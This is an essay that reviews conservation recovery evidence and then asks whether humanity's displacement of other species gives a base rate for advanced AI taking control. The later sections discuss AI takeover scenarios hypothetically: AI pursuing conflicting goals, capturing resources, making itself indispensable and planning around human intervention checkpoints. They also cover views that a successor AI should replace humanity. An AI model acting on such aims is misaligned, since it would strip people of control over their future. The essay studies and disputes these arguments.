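Several large mammals have returned to parts of Europe since governments restricted hunting, conservationists released captive animals and farmers abandoned some poorer land. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Iberian lynx, a wild cat of Spain and Portugal, increased from 94 animals to 2,021. The European bison died out in the wild in the 1920s, leaving about 50 in captivity, but more than 6,000 now live in the wild. Europe had about 1,200 beavers around 1900 and has over a million today. The number of wolves in Europe rose from about 12,000 to 21,500 in the decade to 2022.

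Nobody has a reliable count of these animals from before their declines, so the share of their former numbers they have regained is unknown. That share must be small for bison, which once lived across much of the continent and now live in scattered herds. These recoveries show that large carnivores can live in densely populated countries if people tolerate them.

Unlike ending a hunt, removing introduced predators from an island requires killing some animals to save others. In 2016 Holly Jones and colleagues counted 236 native species that had benefited from the removal of invasive mammals on 181 islands. Only four of those species had moved to a lower category of extinction risk as a direct result. Simkins and colleagues give the example of the Campbell teal, a flightless duck that recovered after conservationists removed the rats from its New Zealand island.

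An eradication has to reach every breeding animal, or the predators soon return. Attempts to remove mice from Gough Island in the South Atlantic and rats from Henderson Island in the Pacific both failed. A genetic study later estimated that just 60 to 80 rats had survived the poison on Henderson, and their descendants repopulated the island.

Whales and island birds still had most of their habitat when the hunting stopped or the rats were gone, an advantage many land animals lack. A forest animal whose habitat is now a wheat field would also need the land back, and people usually depend on that land for their living.

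### Trials of conservation measures

Famous recoveries are a biased sample, because people write about successes. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) combines 186 studies containing 665 trials to estimate how often conservation works. A trial is one measured outcome, such as the numbers of one species, so a study can contain several. Each trial compares the rate of change under a conservation measure with an estimate of the rate without it. The paper sorts the results into categories, which the table illustrates with invented yearly changes.

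| Outcome | Example with action | Example without action | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, and did better than without action | +2% | −1% | 45.4% |
| Declined, but more slowly than without action | −1% | −3% | 20.6% |
| No difference | −1% | −1% | 1.8% |
| Improved, but less than without action | +1% | +3% | 11.6% |
| Declined, and did worse than without action | −3% | −1% | 20.6% |

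Conservation helped in 66% of trials and left things worse than no action would have in 32%. If the measures had no effect, better and worse outcomes should be roughly equally common, so this is decent evidence that conservation usually helps. In some of the failures, herbicides harmed native plants as well as weeds, and in one case in India, pulling out invasive algae spread them further.

The average effect was 3.24 on a scale called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between action and no action by how much the results normally vary. It was highest for controlling invasive and other problem species (7.07) and much lower for protected areas (1.41). These scores do not show how many animals were saved, because a score of 3 could mean three extra birds where counts normally vary by one, or 3,000 where they vary by 1,000.

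The selection of trials is a bigger concern. The team considered only papers in English and kept 186 of the 1,445 they found, because the rest lacked suitable measurements over time. Half of the 186 came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and the typical dataset covered less than five years. The team found little publication bias, but checks for it cannot account for projects that nobody evaluated, and conservation groups that measure their results carefully may also run their projects better than most.

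The choice of sites can bias the individual trials too. Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026) points out that governments tend to put protected areas in remote or politically convenient places. If a remote forest would lose 1% of its trees a year without protection, and an accessible forest loses 5%, a simple comparison wrongly credits a reserve in the remote forest with reducing annual loss by 4 percentage points. Better studies compare sites that are similarly remote, but researchers can match sites only on factors they have measured.

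Langhammer's team searched for papers published up to 2020. The main global results since then come from Red List assessors rather than new field trials. Simkins and colleagues found that 1,220 species of amphibians, birds and mammals had moved to a higher category of extinction risk since 1980 and 201 to a lower one. Nearly all the species that improved had some conservation measure in place, but this is weak evidence, because a possible overlap with a protected area counts as a measure on the list. The assessors' explanations are more useful. Of 128 improvements among birds and mammals, they credited conservation for 91 and other causes for seven, and gave no clear reason for the rest.

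Akçakaya and colleagues used the recovery score from IUCN's Green Status to estimate how 165 species would have fared without conservation. The average score fell from 64% in 1950 to 45% in 2020, and experts judged that it would have fallen to 30% without conservation. On those figures, conservation prevented 15 points of a 34-point decline, a little under half. The species are not a representative sample, and the 30% is a judgement rather than an observation.

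### Restraint after severe losses

These recoveries show that people can hold back from using their power over other species and will sometimes spend a lot of money to restore them, though they rarely did so early. Simkins and colleagues found that the species most likely to improve had been at high risk, had small ranges, and were less often threatened by hunting or habitat loss. Protecting a bird on one small island usually costs much less than giving up farmland across a continent. None of the species had gone from the highest category of risk to the lowest, while 25 had gone the other way. Any tally of recoveries also leaves out species that died out before anyone tried to save them.

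Recovery can also reverse when protection weakens. Lin, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN*, describe the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that came off the threatened lists in 1996 after a recovery programme. Its numbers fell by about 75% between 2001 and 2006. They also report that red-crowned cranes have increased in Japan, where people feed them, while the Chinese population has fallen by over 90% in recent decades. Donors and the public favour charismatic animals, so money does not always go to the species in most danger.

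Political support for limits on killing wild animals can change quickly. The European Union lowered the wolf's legal protection in 2025, after complaints from livestock farmers. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that several countries backed a resolution at that year's meeting that could have allowed commercial whaling to resume, but that it was dropped on the last day.

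## Using the record as a base rate for advanced AI

People have mostly limited their killing of other species only after severe losses. Some writers on AI take this as a warning, because machines much more capable than people might treat us no better than we have treated other species. Most of these writers only draw the comparison, but one, Zach Freitas-Groff, has used figures on extinction and land use to estimate a probability.

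### The second species argument

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the comparison its usual name, the "second species" argument. He worries that AI systems will become better than people at the tasks by which people control the world, leaving humanity as only the second most powerful "species". AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

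1. When people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get it.
2. They get it because they have greater cognitive abilities.
3. So if another "species" had greater cognitive abilities than people, people would lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
4. AI will become such a species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, calling it the gorilla problem. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that apes have essentially no future beyond what people "deign to allow". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses a single premise, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it mainly when he has only two sentences to explain the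 risk.

The argument is about control, and extinction is only one way to lose it. Gorillas still exist, but their survival depends mostly on people.

A gap in ability also does little harm unless the stronger party wants something that conflicts with the weaker party's interests. Ngo's full argument makes four claims: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, (2) those AIs will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, (3) those goals will by default conflict with what people want, and (4) such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident in the first claim, followed by the fourth, third and second. He also says that humans succeeded because of a drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, and that his claims about AI goals may rely too much on thinking of AIs as people. The animal record helps least with the claims about goals, because it covers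 only one dominant species, whose drives came from evolution.

People still make this argument. Russell explained the gorilla problem again in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (October 2026), from the animal campaign group Rise for Animals, cites a similar warning from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and adds that AI is learning from the way people treat animals. That is a separate argument, because an AI could learn from human conduct even if past displacement were a poor guide to its behaviour.

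### Freitas-Groff's estimate

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff asks what share of other species go extinct when a much more capable species appears and, separately, what share of their resources the more capable species captures. The essay won a second prize in the funder Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on AI risk.

For extinction, most of his inputs start from human effects on mammals. He then divides these by the number of great ape or primate species because, to his knowledge, no other ape or primate has caused an extinction. This method treats the other species, such as the orangutan, as newly capable species that did no damage.

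| Share of mammals lost | Humans alone | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The divisors are 8 species or 4 genera for great apes, and 450 species or 72 genera for primates. Freitas-Groff also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place without being smarter than all the animals already there. He estimates that each introduced predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that introduced herbivores don't raise it.

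The division makes an enormous difference, and whether it is right depends on how much more intelligent than people the AI is. Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A moderate advantage in intelligence therefore doesn't seem to bring control, and averaging over the apes reflects this. But the second species argument concerns an advantage as large as the one people have over other animals, which orangutans never had. For an AI that far ahead of people, the undivided figures look like the better comparison.

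Freitas-Groff bases his figures for the first fifty years on two possible speeds for AI. If AI acts at the pace of a biological species, he counts effects like those humans have had as zero. If it acts at the pace of computation, he assumes fifty years is enough for effects that took people tens of thousands of years.

| Outcome within 50 years | Lowest input | Highest input | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
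|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of species extinct | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Share of resources captured | 0.0000000077% | 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |

These come from his summary. His detailed section gives 8.24% and 0.907% for extinction, presumably from a different version of the spreadsheet.

He sets the weights by his own judgement. He starts with equal weights, reduces them where two inputs largely overlap, and occasionally raises the weight of an input he finds especially convincing.

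### Why the two averages differ

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest inputs, while a very small input can greatly lower the geometric mean. The three figures for megafauna species, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, have an arithmetic mean of 19%. Freitas-Groff calculates his geometric means from odds, which here are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives about 1 to 24, or 4%. If the smallest input were ten thousand times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be 19%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.2%.

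This matters because his smallest resource input looks like a mistake. His smallest starting figure is 0.016%, the share of all living biomass in humans and their domesticated animals. His notes call for separate versions of each figure, divided by 8, 450, 4 and 72. Dividing 0.016% by all four numbers, then halving the result to allow for the two speeds, gives the published minimum of 0.0000000077%, so the spreadsheet seems to have divided figures that were already divided. If each version is divided only once and the weights are equal, the geometric mean is about 0.6%, some forty times the published figure. The arithmetic mean is about 7%, close to the published 5.99%.

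Forecasters disagree about which average to use in general. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average. In its example, two experts put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%, which gives a plain average of 5.5% and a geometric mean of the odds equivalent to 3.2%. The plain average seems right for Freitas-Groff's inputs, which are answers from different reference classes. Someone who thinks that three classes are equally likely to be the right guide, and that they imply 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, should put the overall chance at 19%.

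Some inputs are also poor measures of captured resources. The Living Planet Index's 69% decline doesn't measure how much land or food people took. Another input is calculated by extending that decline back for centuries at the rate for 1970 to 1974, when the index had some of its sparsest data. Two more are based on the assumption that people will eventually use all land, although total farmland has shrunk slightly since 2001.

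Freitas-Groff combines the animal record with other reference classes, including asteroids and other known threats, past inventions, product defects, and governments and companies as agents more capable than any individual. Overall, he puts the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He estimates that AGI would control 5% to 60% of current human resources. He gives the animal record the most weight and says that anyone who relies on it more heavily than he does should worry more. He presents this as a rough starting point for further argument.

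That modesty seems appropriate. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that Russell was asked in pre-trial testimony in December 2025 whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. He answered that people need confidence that the risk is no worse than the background risk from events such as asteroid impacts. He added that he couldn't say where other widely quoted estimates came from.

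### How the base rate depends on the class and the outcome

The figures in earlier sections give very different base rates without any of Freitas-Groff's adjustments.

| Reference class | Extinction | Large decline | Loss of control over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land vertebrates, since 1500 | 1% | | 37% to 81% of land |
| Island endemics, since 1500 | 3% | | |
| Megafauna, after people arrived | About 50% | About 95% | |
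| Other human species | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 95% figure combines the extinct megafauna with the 91% of surviving species whose numbers fell in the genetic study by Bergman's group. It depends on the sampled survivors being typical and most of the declines being large. In the last column, 37% is the share of ice-free land that people farm, and 81% is the share they live on or use in some way. Both are shares of land, so they aren't directly comparable with shares of species. The blank cells still have minimum values, because an extinct species has also declined and lost its land.

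The base rate for extinction rises from 1% in the top row of the table to 100% in the bottom row. The choice of outcome matters nearly as much as the choice of row, because people took over at least a third of the land during a period in which about 1% of land vertebrates died out. The table can therefore be used to support either a reassuring estimate or a frightening one.

It isn't obvious which row people belong in. They are large and breed slowly, like the megafauna, and they have never met a more capable species, just as some island birds had never met a rat. But they also live on every continent and in nearly every habitat, and species with large ranges have had the lowest risk of extinction. Other human species are the closest match in biology and way of life, but there were only a few such species, and nobody knows how much of their disappearance modern humans caused. These traits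 mattered because of how people and their animals killed other species, and an AI might not act in those ways at all.

### Many species, one newcomer

The extinction record covers 31,865 species of land vertebrates but contains fewer independent cases than that, because the same ships, rats and farming methods affected many species at once. According to Wiens and Saban, 26 of the 32 bird genera that died out on islands lived in the Mascarene Islands, Hawaii or New Zealand. Ten of the 17 mammal genera lost on islands lived in the West Indies.

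Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such clustering reduces a sample:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of cases, and r measures how alike their outcomes tend to be, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Nobody has measured r for this record, but if it were only 0.05, the effective sample from 31,865 species would be about 20. With any r near that value, adding thousands more species would hardly increase the effective sample.

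The larger problem is that people were the stronger party every time. The record has many weaker parties but only one dominant species, and a forecast about AI needs to know how dominant newcomers vary. Suppose the question is simply whether a newly capable species causes widespread extinctions. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

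probability = (successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1)

If humans are the only relevant case, the formula gives 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%. If all eight great apes count, it gives 17%, and if all 450 primates count, 0.3%. The evidence is the same each time, so the answer depends almost entirely on which cases are counted.

Large mammals fared much better alongside humans in Africa than in Australia. If that was because African animals had time to adapt to human hunters, a gradual arrival may be less dangerous than a sudden one. That is mildly encouraging for people if AI improves slowly, though the animals may have had millions of years to adapt.

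Species that are alive today may also still die out. Zhang and colleagues class 622 island endemics as Critically Endangered, 8.2% of the total. If all of them died out, the share extinct would rise from 3% to 11%, and if every threatened island endemic died out, it would rise to 37%. Conservation may well save many of them, and Wiens and Saban find that extinctions have slowed in the best-studied groups. But the share extinct cannot fall, so today's figure is a minimum. Population declines, unlike extinctions, can reverse, as they have for humpback whales.

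### Intelligence as the cause of human dominance

AI Impacts lists several objections to the second species argument. One is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals, since elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. Another is that "cognitive abilities" is too vague, because a calculator does sums better than any person but controls nothing. A third is that people may dominate because culture lets them store knowledge and pass it on, not because individuals are clever.

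The record supports the objection about culture. People in 1850 were presumably no less intelligent than people today, but farmland has nearly tripled since then because of changes in tools, population and organisation. However, this changes the second premise more than it weakens the conclusion. AI systems can also store and share knowledge, and could build on one another's work. The argument then needs AI to surpass human societies, which is harder than surpassing one person. The examples of elephants and calculators are good reasons to doubt that just any advantage in thinking would be enough, but they don't show that a very large and general one wouldn't be.

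*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) goes further and denies that superior intelligence is the key factor in extinctions. It points to the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals, many of them more intelligent than plants. Similarly, rats introduced to islands wiped out birds that were not obviously less clever than rats. These examples show that a species can destroy others without being more intelligent. They don't count against the second species argument, which depends on a different claim, that great intelligence is enough to bring control. If anything, they suggest that a newcomer can do great damage without intending any.

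### Resources and dependence

According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another extinct by hunting or overconsuming it, by changing the climate or habitat, or by competing for resources. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because it can't physically hunt people, and people control how much it affects the climate and supply its energy, materials and chips. They expect AI to preserve humans because it depends on them, as people depend on plants for oxygen.

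Having different needs gives less protection than this suggests. The farmers who drained the sedge deer's valleys had no use for sedge, but they wanted the land it grew on. According to the essay itself, AI needs energy, raw materials and power plants, all of which people use too. Freitas-Groff makes a related reply, that hunting, disease and the rest are all examples of a species expanding without regard to its neighbours.

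Kornetzke (2026) suggests in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that a sufficiently capable AI could instead leave and use matter and energy elsewhere in the solar system. It could also negotiate with people, deter them or make itself indispensable, so a conflict of goals need not lead to extermination. He is right, and most wild species have survived human dominance. But distant resources protect people only if AI prefers them to nearer ones, and people have seldom left good land alone because there was more of it further away.

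Dependence is a better protection, but it may not last. Horse numbers fell after tractors arrived. Richards and colleagues accept that if mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants all ran without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. But they argue that the path to such an economy would be long and that each major step would give people a chance to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and treats it as one of three popular arguments for scepticism.

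A checkpoint helps only if people notice it and act. Whalers could see that humpbacks were becoming scarce decades before governments protected the species. People would have a much stronger motive to protect themselves than whales, but an intelligent opponent could plan around the checkpoints. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in 2015 by asking why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched humanity off, although they had good reasons to.

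### Designing the newcomer

The most important difference is that people are building AI, whereas wild animals had no say in what humans wanted. Carlsmith makes the same point about comparing AI to an alien landing, since here people are building the aliens. If developers can give AI aims that include human welfare, the animal record could be almost irrelevant to how AI treats people.

Whether designers can control an AI's goals is a technical question that we can't answer by counting extinct species. Ngo thinks the existing tools for shaping AI goals are inadequate, and designing a system gains people little if they can't control its goals. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that better engineering may not remove the danger, because every major ability that general intelligence brings could also cause a catastrophe through misuse or accident. This is a good reason to expect that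 any very capable AI would be able to displace people, but a much weaker reason to think it would try to.

Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether the animal figures are too high or too low for AI. They could be too high because people may get to design the AI. He leans slightly towards too low, because an AI that could improve itself might be further ahead of people than people are of other animals. Both adjustments could be large, so the animal record can't support a precise probability. It does show that a large gap in capability can be very dangerous for the weaker party, even when the stronger one has no ill will towards it.

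### Prediction and justification

Some people go beyond prediction and think a more capable successor should replace humanity, or that it would be no great loss if one did. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found six speakers who described AI as a successor species. In their reasoning, humans lose any unique role, become a "biological bottleneck" and end up marginalised or obsolete. This is a prediction, but words like "obsolete" can easily make it sound like a judgment about whether people deserve to keep their place.

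In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) worries about people who would endorse the verdict. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by total well-being, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

The animal record doesn't support that view. Land now supports far more mammal weight than in 1850, but that doesn't show the land is better used, because weight doesn't measure how well livestock live or how much the lost wild animals mattered. Even an undoubtedly better use would not by itself give anyone the right to take the land. Colonial governments often justified claiming land by saying that settlers would farm it more productively than the people already living there, and few people now accept that argument.

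The frequency of displacement also doesn't justify it. Rats have displaced many island birds, and nobody concludes that the rats were entitled to the islands. Conversely, believing that people wronged the animals they displaced is not by itself a reason to think a similar displacement of people is less likely.
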